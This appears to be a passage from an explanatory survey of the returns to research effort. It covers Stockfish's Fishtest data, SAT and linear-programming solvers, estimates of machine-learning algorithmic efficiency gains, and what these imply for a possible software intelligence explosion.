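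The estimate of r is about 0.25 (standard error 0.056), not far from the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues estimated. Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, and in six of them lambda came out negative, which would mean that extra research slows progress. The standard error is small only because they assumed that lambda is not negative and discarded those six.

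The data also don't rule out a lambda of zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. If lambda were zero, chance would still improve the fit this much about 13% of the time. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the 0.25 estimate is reliable only if one already believes, on other grounds, that this measure of research drives productivity. It is much more plausible that spending on intellectual property is a poor measure of research than that research has no effect. If it is a poor measure, the 0.25 estimate compares two trends that may have little to do with each other.

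### How Stockfish keeps its records

Stockfish is a free chess program that any developer can try to improve. Proposed changes go to Fishtest, a system that uses volunteers' computers to play the new version against the old one. According to Chess for All Ages (2015), quoting Wikipedia, developers accept or reject a change after tens of thousands of games. For Stockfish 15, the team tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200.

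Erdil and colleagues use the number of tests completed per day, averaged over 30 days, as research effort. Their output series starts from 255 measurements of Elo, the rating scale on which a 100-point advantage means scoring about 64% of the points against an opponent. Elo is not a measure of efficiency, so they convert it into the extra computing time that would have brought the same gain. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a wiki page of test results, puts a 1% speedup at 1.43 Elo points in longer games, which leads to:

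efficiency gain = exp(Elo gain / 143)

A gain of 99 points therefore counts as a doubling of efficiency, equivalent to running the old version on a computer twice as fast.

| | Best estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| Lambda | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side:

0.825 ± 1.96 × 0.15 = 0.53 to 1.12

The estimate of r is 1.2 standard errors below the threshold of 1, so the data weakly suggest that r is below 1 but don't rule out a value above it. Beta is more than seven standard errors above zero, so ideas for Stockfish did get harder to find. Each time Stockfish's efficiency doubled, the same rate of testing produced efficiency gains about 28% smaller in percentage terms. Doubling the number of tests sped up progress by only about 31%.

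Efficiency grew 55% a year and tests grew 23%, so dividing the growth rates would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times the maximum likelihood estimate of 0.825. At the lower value, tests growing at 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so Stockfish improved much faster over the decade than its growth in tests could sustain.

Lambda and beta can be estimated separately here because the number of tests and the engine's efficiency do not rise in step. The evidence that testing matters is also stronger than the equivalent evidence for research effort in the US economy, with a p-value of 0.004 rather than 0.13. Erdil and colleagues also fitted two models to the first 80% of the data, one with lambda fixed at zero and one with lambda free. The model with lambda free assigned about 16 times as much probability to the remaining 20%. This modestly supports an effect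 of testing on progress, but part of the link could run the other way, since volunteers may donate more computer time when the engine is improving quickly. Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this.

### Tests, games or developers

Tests do not correspond one-to-one with ideas, because one change usually goes through a round of fast games and then a round of slower ones. Fishtest's *Creating my first test* also describes tuning runs, which adjust the engine's existing settings. Other measures of effort grew at quite different rates.

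Volunteers' computers played about 165 million games on Fishtest in its first two years or so, up to April 2015, and about a billion in the year before Stockfish 15 came out in 2022. The number of games played per year therefore grew about 33% a year, compounded continuously. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Fishtest had 162 developers in June 2018 and 363 in July 2024, which is growth of about 13% a year on the same basis.

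The choice of effort measure matters because r is calculated per doubling of effort. If games grew 33% for every 23% growth in tests, then measured in games, the same progress took more doublings, and r falls from 0.83 to just under 0.6. Counting developers instead raises it to about 1.5. These conversions are rough, since the counts cover different years and would not move exactly in step with tests. Even so, the range of about 0.6 to 1.5 is wider than the statistical interval. Games mostly measure computing power and developers measure people, so whether r exceeds 1 in chess may depend on which of the two counts as research.

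### A neural network from Japanese chess

The largest jump in the Stockfish data came from NNUE, a small neural network whose design originated outside the project. A chess engine searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. Until August 2020, Stockfish scored them with rules that experts wrote by hand and tuned on Fishtest. The developers then added NNUE, which learns to score positions from millions of examples. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a gain of about 90 Elo points, which by the formula nearly doubled the engine's efficiency.

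Yu Nasu had introduced the method in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. YaneuraOu, a shogi developer, wrote in *Stockfish NNUE* (2020) that shogi programmers had themselves borrowed heavily from Stockfish for about five years, with almost nothing to give back. Borrowing has continued since, and the release notes for Stockfish 16 mention its use of data from a rival engine, Leela Chess Zero.

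The number of Fishtest tests leaves out the work on shogi that contributed to some of Stockfish's measured progress, which makes r for Stockfish alone look too high. Counting everyone who works on game-playing programs could instead raise the estimate. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow measures of effort often grow much faster than broad ones while a field is new, because they start from a lower base. If the wider community grew more slowly than Fishtest, the same progress came from fewer doublings of effort, so r would be higher.

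The statistical model allows for jumps, so a single jump does not necessarily ruin the estimate. But histories simulated from the fitted model rarely include a jump as large as the one in 2020. The survey's check on the last 20% of the data also works only because that jump falls in the first 80%.

### Faster computers and the value of an Elo point

The formula for converting Elo into efficiency is also questionable. The wiki page gives the rule of 1.43 Elo points per 1% speedup only for speedups below about 5%, but the estimate applies it to a decade of gains. The same page describes a direct test, which gives the older engine extra thinking time until the two engines are equally strong.

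In fast games, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to match it, and in slower games about 16 times. The Elo gap was about 165 points in both cases, for which the formula gives a factor of only 3.2. (The 16 is an extrapolation, because the listed matches stop at eight times as long, where Stockfish 17 was still 46 points ahead.)

If the formula understated every earlier gain in the same proportion, r would be about 1.3 on the fast games and 2.0 on the slower ones. The comparison covers only the versions from 2021 to 2024, so it can't replace the main estimate, but it shows that the choice of formula alone could move r across the threshold.

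The gap between six and 16 also shows that hardware affects what looks like a pure software measure. A faster computer helps an engine in much the same way as more thinking time, so the newer version's advantage grows with the hardware, as it did for SAT solvers. A forum post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposes measuring this by playing engines from distant years against each other on the old machines and again on the new ones.

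Hardware also contributes to the research itself. According to Stockfish 16's release notes, Fishtest can now run tests on tens of thousands of processor cores, and according to those for Stockfish 17.1, reliable testing resources are key to the engine's progress. The project has therefore never had to improve its software on a fixed set of computers.

### SAT solvers and linear programming

For other software, Erdil and colleagues had one average speedup per field, and they measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject, using the OpenAlex database. They applied the Bayesian method to two areas of machine learning, SAT solvers, and linear programming.

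| Field | Output data | Ratio of growth rates | Estimate of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 66 yearly changes | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.36 (95%) |
| Stockfish | 255 measurements | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) |
| SAT solvers | one average | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 (90%) |
| Linear programming | one average | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.1 (90%) |

The interval for the US economy comes from the standard error of 0.056 and so assumes that lambda is positive.

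The interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, although Epoch AI says in its summary that none of the four Bayesian results is significantly above 1. But the SAT speedup has the weakest evidence of any in the table. Fichte and colleagues counted solved problems rather than measuring a speedup, so the survey combines Moore's law with their finding that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware to get a doubling every two years, or 41% a year. Measured hardware speedups suggest 16% to 20% a year, which would lower the ratio of growth rates from 4.2 to about 2, still above 1.

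For linear programming, the speedup is better supported, since Koch and colleagues timed old and new solvers on one machine. The measure of research effort is weaker because it counts all authors who write about linear programming, including those who use it to plan production, and there is no evidence that their number grew in line with the few who write solvers. The interval for returns to research effort runs from 0.25 to 3.1, so the field could resemble the whole economy or come close to the chip industry.

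### From chess engines to AI

Chess is relevant to AI software because Stockfish's progress is measured by the computing time needed to play equally well. This is close to measuring how much work a given stock of chips can do, which is what the feedback loop of AI systems improving AI software depends on. Epoch AI gives Stockfish more weight than its other software estimates because the data are better, and calls the Stockfish result weak evidence against runaway acceleration.

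An r just below 1 would slow progress only gradually. With Stockfish's lambda and beta, growth in the loop is proportional to A^(0.392 − 0.476), so each doubling of efficiency slows growth by about 6%. After ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, growth would still be 56% as fast as at the start. With r at 1.12, the top of the interval, and the same beta, each doubling would speed growth up by about 4%. The two cases would look much alike for the first several doublings.

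But Stockfish has no such loop. A better engine doesn't write code, and it doesn't reduce the computer time needed for the next test, because test games run on a fixed clock. The estimate therefore describes what happened when people and computing power grew together. It doesn't show how much faster Stockfish would improve if the number of programmers rose a hundredfold while Fishtest stayed the same size.

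Chess is also unusually easy to experiment in. Fishtest's fast games give each side ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, the goal never changes, and software can score every result. Developers can therefore try 13,000 changes to find 200 worth keeping. AI researchers often have to train a model to test an idea, and a change that helps a small model may fail on a large one.

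## How fast have machine learning algorithms improved?

Between 2012 and 2023, the compute (total number of calculations) needed to train a language model to a given standard fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Newer estimates of the yearly factor range from 3 to 60. Researchers estimate this by choosing a fixed test score and comparing how much compute a model needs to reach it with older and newer algorithms. The estimates are easier to compare in log points, where halving the compute counts as 0.69 and cutting it tenfold counts as 2.3. On that scale, chip density grew by about 0.35 a year under Moore's law, and integer programming solvers improved by about 0.2 a year in the two decades to 2020.

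### Training a model and running it

Training is one long computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to fit a large body of data. Running the finished model, called inference, takes much less computation per answer. Training and inference efficiency can improve at different rates. A "reasoning" model, for example, writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, so it can score higher with the same training compute but needs more compute for each answer.

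Developers can also use extra compute in training to reduce the compute needed to run the model (inference). They can train a small model on far more data than usual (overtraining) or on a large model's answers (distillation). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold in this way takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

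Inference efficiency matters more for the feedback loop of AI systems improving AI software, because it determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that if AI systems did all the research, the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce a hundredfold "over months or years". A hundredfold gain is 4.6 log points, which would take more than four years at 1 log point a year and a little over a year at 4.

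### From images to language

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, 2020) used AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, as its baseline. By 2019, researchers could train a network to the same accuracy with 1/44 of the compute. The compute required fell by about 0.5 log points a year, halving roughly every 16 months. The method is simple, but it tracks only one level of accuracy and relies on published models.

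In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu studied the same image collection, ImageNet, with a statistical model of how accuracy depends on compute, data and the date. They found that compute requirements halved about every 9 months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), or 0.9 log points a year. The two studies cover slightly different years, but their results probably differ mostly because of their methods.

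Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, then applied the statistical approach to text. Published language models differ in size, training data and score all at once, so it is rarely possible to look up what a fixed score cost in different years. Ho and colleagues inferred it from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learned from:

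error = floor + a / N^p + b / D^q

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and a, b, p and q are constants. The floor is the error that would remain however large N and D became. Ho and colleagues usually left it out because they could not estimate it reliably from their data.

Suppose two models have the same N and D, but the one published two years later makes fewer errors. It does as well as an older model with more parameters and more text would have done. Ho and colleagues therefore credit it with a larger "effective" N and D, and assume that better algorithms raise both at a constant rate each year. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add:

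growth in effective compute = growth in effective N + growth in effective D

For instance, if a year of better algorithms improved a model as much as 60% more parameters and 70% more text would, it would be equivalent to using 1.6 × 1.7, or about 2.7, times as much compute.

Ho and colleagues fitted this model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predict text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, compute requirements halve every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a fall of 1.0 log points a year, with a range of 0.6 to 1.8.

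A single idea can match a year or more of this average progress. In 2022, researchers found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting this cut the compute needed by the largest models two- to fourfold, equivalent to 8 to 17 months of progress at the average rate.

The estimate leaves out everything developers do after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or prompting it to reason step by step. These techniques can greatly improve a model's performance in programming and mathematics, so the estimate probably understates progress in those areas.

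### Putting many tests on one scale

AI models often reach nearly full marks on a new test within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assume that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, and the best available models gained about 0.55 a year.

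To separate algorithms from compute, Ho and colleagues write:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, Meta used the same algorithms and data to train models of several sizes, so the differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models:

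saving in compute = 0.297 / 0.168 ≈ 1.8 log points a year, or about 6 times

The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of about 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and about 20 times a year. A lower k raises the estimate in two ways. Compute explains less of the improvement, so algorithms must explain more, and each unit of capability corresponds to more compute. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it. Their overall range is 1 to 50 times a year.

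Other methods give different central estimates from the same data. Estimating k from all the models at once gives 2.7 times a year. That is probably too low, because newer models had both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the gains from algorithms are attributed to compute. A regression on compute and release date together gives about 20 times a year. Ho and colleagues also looked for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute. Depending on the capability level, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year.

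### What it costs to run a model

Companies rarely publish how much compute their models use to answer a question, but they do publish prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices per token (a word or part of a word) from archived copies of the website Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it used on a test to get the cost of running the test. They estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, leaving out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and cost.

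On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year. Gundlach and colleagues then looked only at open-weight models to remove the effect of falling profit margins, which lowered the factor to 4.6. Anyone can download and host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Dividing by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware left a factor of 3.2 a year, or 1.2 log points. The 90% interval for that factor is 1.5 to 6.8.

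The hardware adjustment is probably a little too large. Dividing by 1.43 assumes that the cost of a calculation falls 30% a year, but the Epoch AI page that Gundlach and colleagues cite reports, according to its title, that performance per dollar rises 30% a year. Dividing by 1.3 instead would give a rate of 3.5 times a year.

The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, even those that earlier models had beaten, the hardware-adjusted cost of a given GPQA Diamond score didn't fall. They suggest that many developers aim for things other than low cost, such as speed. The rate also depends heavily on the score. Before any adjustment, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores, but only 1.7 for the lowest.

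Token prices fall much faster in Epoch AI's own series, which Ben Cottier and three colleagues published in 2025. Tadepalli reports that they fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. The series doesn't separate better algorithms from cheaper hardware or thinner margins. Gundlach and colleagues add that it tracks the price per token, while newer models use more tokens per answer. It also begins a year earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and includes far fewer models per test.

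### Matching earlier models with less compute

The highest estimates of training efficiency gains measure catch-up progress, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, compares models from 2023 to 2025 using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests. For each level of the index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them.

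The median of these lines is a 16-fold saving per year. An average that gives more weight to some levels, based on judgement, is about 60-fold. For the following year, MIRI expected a saving of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, agreed in an online discussion that a threefold saving per year is too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

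| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Times a year | Log points a year | Range in log points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training, images | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 0.5 | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training, images | about a decade from 2012 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Training, text prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.8 (95%) |
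| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training, best models on 38 tests | 2023–2025 | 6 | 1.8 | 0 to 3.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference, without hardware gains | 2024–2025 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.9 (90%) |
| MIRI, median | Training, catch-up | 2023–2025 | 16 | 2.8 | none given |
| MIRI, weighted average | Training, catch-up | 2023–2025 | 60 | 4.1 | none given |
| Epoch AI token prices | Inference, hardware and margins included | from 2023 | 9 to 900 | 2.2 to 6.8 | varies by test and score |

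### Why the estimates are so far apart

Catch-up estimates start from the first model to reach a given level of performance, which often uses more compute than necessary. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year. Ho and colleagues (2025) use this pair to warn against reading efficiency gains directly from individual models. The trillion-fold gain on the maximum subarray problem has the same weakness.

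A developer that is catching up can also distil a stronger model, and its total then leaves out the compute used to build that model. MIRI's rates may reflect a good deal of distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled, and adding them back lowered the estimate slightly, from about 6 to about 5 times a year. That suggests distillation matters less than the choice of starting point, but developers often don't disclose it, so the main sample may already have included some distilled models.

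Estimates based on training compute also count gains that users pay for when they run the model. Every model that set a new high on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Their formula includes only training compute, so it attributes the whole improvement to better algorithms, even though some of it comes from longer answers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on a test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending per test.

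Inference estimates, by contrast, can overstate algorithmic progress, because extra training compute can make a model cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the training compute of the most advanced models grew 4.5 times a year, or 1.5 log points. If developers had used all the extra compute to make models cheaper to run, at the exchange rate above, inference would have become cheaper by about 0.75 to 1.5 log points a year without any better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues measured a rate of 1.2, which falls within that range. Developers used much of the extra compute to build more capable models instead, so its true contribution to cheaper inference must be smaller. That contribution still matters for the feedback loop, because a developer with a fixed stock of chips could not keep making inference cheaper through ever larger training runs.

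The data are also weak. Outsiders have to estimate how much compute went into most commercial models, and developers may inflate their scores by tuning models to popular tests. Ho and colleagues checked for tuning by comparing tests whose results developers publish with tests whose results they don't. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the published tests. That difference equals about a fifth of a year's progress and could easily be due to chance, so overstated scores probably explain little of the gap between estimates.

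Tadepalli combines four estimates, with half the weight on Gundlach and colleagues' inference figure. The others are two training estimates, one for images and one for text, by Erdil, Besiroglu, Ho and their colleagues, and a figure from a study that retrained old models to find which gains depend on scale. The weighted average is 0.92 log points a year, with a range of 0.42 to 2.02. The training and inference rates are close (1.0 and 1.2), which he takes as a sign that they agree, but they cover different years and tests, and both intervals are wide enough that the match could be a coincidence. About 1 log point a year is still a better starting point than MIRI's figures for counting how many AI researchers a set of chips can run, because MIRI's figures concern training.

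### Has progress slowed?

None of the estimates shows a clear slowdown. The rates in the table mostly rise over time, but they come from different methods, so they don't show that progress has sped up. Even a steady rate could still mean ideas are getting harder to find, since far more people worked on AI in later years.

The main formula in the 2024 study of language models assumes a constant rate of progress, so the study could not have detected a slowdown. Versions of the formula that let the scaling law change over time predicted the data almost as well. An average over eleven years may also hide large jumps. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), 72% of the gains it measured, in log terms, came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

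*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points to an acceleration instead. The best models gained 0.35 capability units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. But these gains reflect larger training runs as well as better algorithms. And when Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a constant rate of progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time. Reasoning models, which arrived a few months after the change, may account for much of the faster progress. If so, the acceleration could be a one-off jump, like the tenfold gain in integer programming in 1998.

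Gundlach and colleagues' results for GPQA Diamond come closest to showing a slowdown. The best score below a fixed cost has levelled off, while the best score at any cost has kept rising. On their other two tests, which cover competition mathematics and software engineering, scores rose at about the same rate with or without a cost limit. In mathematics, a model that cost $0.10 to run on the test did about as well as a $1.00 model had three months earlier.

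## Are ideas getting harder to find in machine learning?

By the measure that Bloom and colleagues applied to chips, ideas are getting harder to find in machine learning much faster than they did in chips. Leading AI companies have more than doubled their staff every year since late 2022, and efficiency gains have not sped up to match. On the usual figures, research productivity halves about every ten months in AI software, compared with about every ten years in chips. But AI software also improves very quickly, so the returns to research effort, r, are close to 1. Most central estimates of r for AI lie between just under 1 and about 2, and nearly all of their intervals include 1.

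### An early attempt with test scores

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 master's thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, appears to be the first attempt to apply the method to AI. According to What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, he measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers on a topic, and progress by scores on standard tests, including 56 for computer vision (software that interprets images).

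The number of computer vision researchers rose about tenfold, but progress on the tests did not visibly speed up, so the improvement per researcher fell. Besiroglu found the same pattern in language processing and in machine learning on graphs, which represent networks.

Test scores show the direction of the trend, but they are a poor basis for estimating r. Many can't exceed 100%, so progress has to slow near the top even if researchers are as productive as ever. Scores also rise when developers use more compute, so some of the progress Besiroglu credited to researchers probably came from bigger computers. These two problems bias estimates of research productivity in opposite directions. Later studies mostly avoid both by measuring algorithmic efficiency instead.

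*Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, a forum post, finds that the average team size and the number of citations both increased in AI papers from 1983 to 2023, and more steeply in prominent AI papers posted online in the last decade or so. These trends are also indirect evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge would lead us to expect growing teams, but training large models also takes more engineers, whether or not new ideas have become scarcer.

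### Staff growth against efficiency growth

Repeating the chip calculation for AI requires growth rates for efficiency and research effort. For efficiency, Tadepalli uses 0.92 log points a year, an average that gives half its weight to the falling cost of running models. He measures research effort by headcount at the leading AI companies. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year (0.85 log points) since it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Epoch AI's data on AI companies' headcount give about 0.88 log points. Tadepalli uses 0.86.

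If efficiency keeps growing at the same rate while the staff grows, research productivity falls at the rate of staff growth:

research productivity after one year: e^(−0.86) ≈ 0.42 of its starting level

returns to research effort: r = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

So research productivity falls by 58% a year. At this rate, it would fall 18-fold in AI software in less than three and a half years, while the same fall took 43 years in the chip industry. The table compares the two, with lambda set to 1 for both.

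| | Chips, 1971–2014 | AI software |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the technology, log points a year | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Growth of research effort, log points a year | 0.068 | 0.86 |
| Fall in research productivity in one year | 7% | 58% |
| Time for research productivity to halve | 10 years | 10 months |
| Beta | 0.2 | 0.93 |
| Fall in research productivity per doubling of the technology | 13% | 48% |
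| r | 5.1 | 1.07 |

AI software has improved faster than chips mostly because AI companies expanded their staff about 13 times as fast as the chip industry did. But AI software looks harder to keep improving. Each doubling of efficiency cuts what the same staff can achieve next by about half, compared with 13% for chips.

The two growth rates cover different years. The staff figures start in late 2022, the main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025, and the other efficiency figures mostly go back to 2012. Research productivity still fell despite this mismatch, because keeping it constant would have required efficiency growth to speed up far more than it did. Staff growing by 0.86 log points a year increases 13-fold in three years. If each person had stayed as productive, efficiency growth would also have risen 13-fold, from 0.92 to about 12 log points a year. The compute needed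 for a fixed result would then fall by a factor of more than 100,000 every year, whereas MIRI's highest average for training is a factor of 60.

### Other ways to count research effort

The figure of 0.86 comes from a few companies that were small when the count began. Bloom and colleagues had the same problem with chips, where Intel's research effort grew 347-fold but the whole industry's grew only 18-fold. Tadepalli mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grow by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. Using that growth rate instead of the companies' would raise r to about 4.4, close to the value for chips.

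Company headcount also includes people who do no research, such as sales teams, and OpenAI has hired many people to sell and support its products since 2022. If its research staff grew more slowly than its total staff, r is higher than 1.07.

Including computers in the count lowers r. Bloom and colleagues divided all research spending by a wage, so their "effective researchers" included equipment. AI companies spend about two thirds of their research budgets on compute, according to an estimate by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that Tadepalli reports, and that spending has grown 3.7 times a year, or 1.3 log points. Weighting compute and staff by their shares of the budget gives:

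growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15 log points a year

This is the closest match to the method that Bloom and colleagues used for chips, apart from an adjustment for rising pay. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) fits idea production functions to two established uses of deep learning, using data on the computing resources behind papers on two popular vision tasks. In these fields, new ideas depend notably more on capital, such as computing equipment, than they do in US science and engineering generally.

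| What counts as research effort | Growth, log points a year | Yearly fall in research productivity | r, if efficiency grows 0.92 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 19% | 4.4 |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 0.86 | 58% | 1.07 |
| Company staff and compute, weighted by cost | 1.15 | 68% | 0.80 |

Research productivity falls on all three counts, and even the slowest fall is faster than the one for chips. The evidence is weaker for the sector-wide count. Sector staff growing 23% a year would not quite double in three years, and estimates of the rate of efficiency growth are too rough to rule out that it also doubled, in which case research productivity would not have fallen.

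No one has a good count of AI researchers worldwide. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, put the number in the hundreds of thousands. They start from attendance at 14 major AI conferences in 2023, which totaled 63,000, with 16,000 at the largest. Some people attended several conferences, so between 16,000 and 63,000 individuals went to at least one, and most researchers probably went to none. This estimate is rough and covers only one year, but estimating r requires the growth rate of the number of researchers.

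### Estimates from authors and papers

Research papers offer a longer record than company staff numbers, and they also cover universities. Erdil and colleagues used papers in the survey that also produced the Stockfish estimate. For computer vision, they counted the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. They combined this count with the finding that the compute needed to train an image classifier halved about every nine months, using the same Bayesian method as for SAT solvers. Eth and Davidson report a median r of 1.4, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4.

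The same survey gives an r of 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. That estimate is based on how much practice a program needs to reach a fixed score on Atari video games. A program that learns from half as many games may do more computation on each one, so the estimate is weak evidence of how many AI researchers a set of chips could run.

Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise in 2025, using the number of papers instead of the number of authors and adding language models. Tadepalli lists their central estimates as 1.26 for vision (interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (interval 1.07 to 3.21). Their central estimate for reinforcement learning is also above 1, but only the language interval lies entirely above 1.

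But Ho and Whitfill also made a second estimate for language models, based on OpenAI's staff and compute spending instead of papers. With effort growing 1.15 log points a year and training efficiency growing about 1.1, r is:

1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The two estimates for language models, 1.89 and 0.96, use similar rates of efficiency growth. They differ by a factor of two mainly because OpenAI's inputs grew much faster than the number of papers. The intervals around the first estimate allow for chance and for uncertainty about the growth rates, but they depend on the assumption that the number of papers tracks research effort, so they don't include any error in that assumption.

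### Estimates with adjustments

Eth and Davidson ask whether AI systems that took over AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps speeding itself up on a fixed stock of chips. To answer this, they look for a value of r that covers all AI software, including improvements that the vision estimate misses. They start from the 1.4 for vision and argue that the true value is probably higher.

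One reason is that the vision estimate leaves out what developers do after the main training run. A single such technique, like connecting a model to tools, often improves performance as much as five times more training compute would. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that these techniques are worth about a factor of 3 a year, similar to its estimate of 2.8 for better training algorithms. Including them would roughly double the estimated rate of progress, and so double r. Another reason is that new abilities have made AI more useful than cheaper versions of old abilities have. Eth and Davidson think this could plausibly double r again. Their best guess is that r lies between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty.

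Their other evidence is a rough calculation for algorithms in general. Sherry and Thompson found that the median algorithm family improved 28% a year on problems with a billion items. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of US computer programmers grew 12-fold and the number of computer science graduates 20- to 25-fold, or around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson rightly advise taking this with "an especially large grain of salt", since most programmers and graduates use algorithms rather than invent them. The result also depends on problem size. The median improvement was 15% a year for a million items and 6% for a thousand, which would make r about 2 and 0.9 respectively.

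*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, makes the adjustments one by one. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published both this paper and the earlier one. Davidson and Houlden define a doubling of software as any improvement that helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

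| Step | Change | r |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Include gains made after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × about 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger computers to find new algorithms for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

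The factor of 2 is based on small machine learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of differences in human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. The 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how long the training efficiency of image classifiers takes to double. Epoch AI estimates 9 months, and OpenAI estimates 16 months for training to a fixed level of accuracy. For the last step, Davidson and Houlden assume that software can become about ten billion times more efficient before it reaches its limits, and that r falls by the same amount with each tenfold gain until it reaches zero at those limits. They expect about three tenfold gains by 2030.

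The final estimate of r, 1.2, is close to the initial 1.4 only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out. Without the adjustment for more capable models, r would be about 0.6, which is below the threshold of 1, and without the one for larger computers it would be about 2.1. Both adjustments rest partly on judgement. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume that r could be up to three times higher or lower than the median, from 0.4 to 3.6, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale. This gives a probability of about 60% that r is above 1. The range expresses their uncertainty and is not a confidence interval calculated from data.

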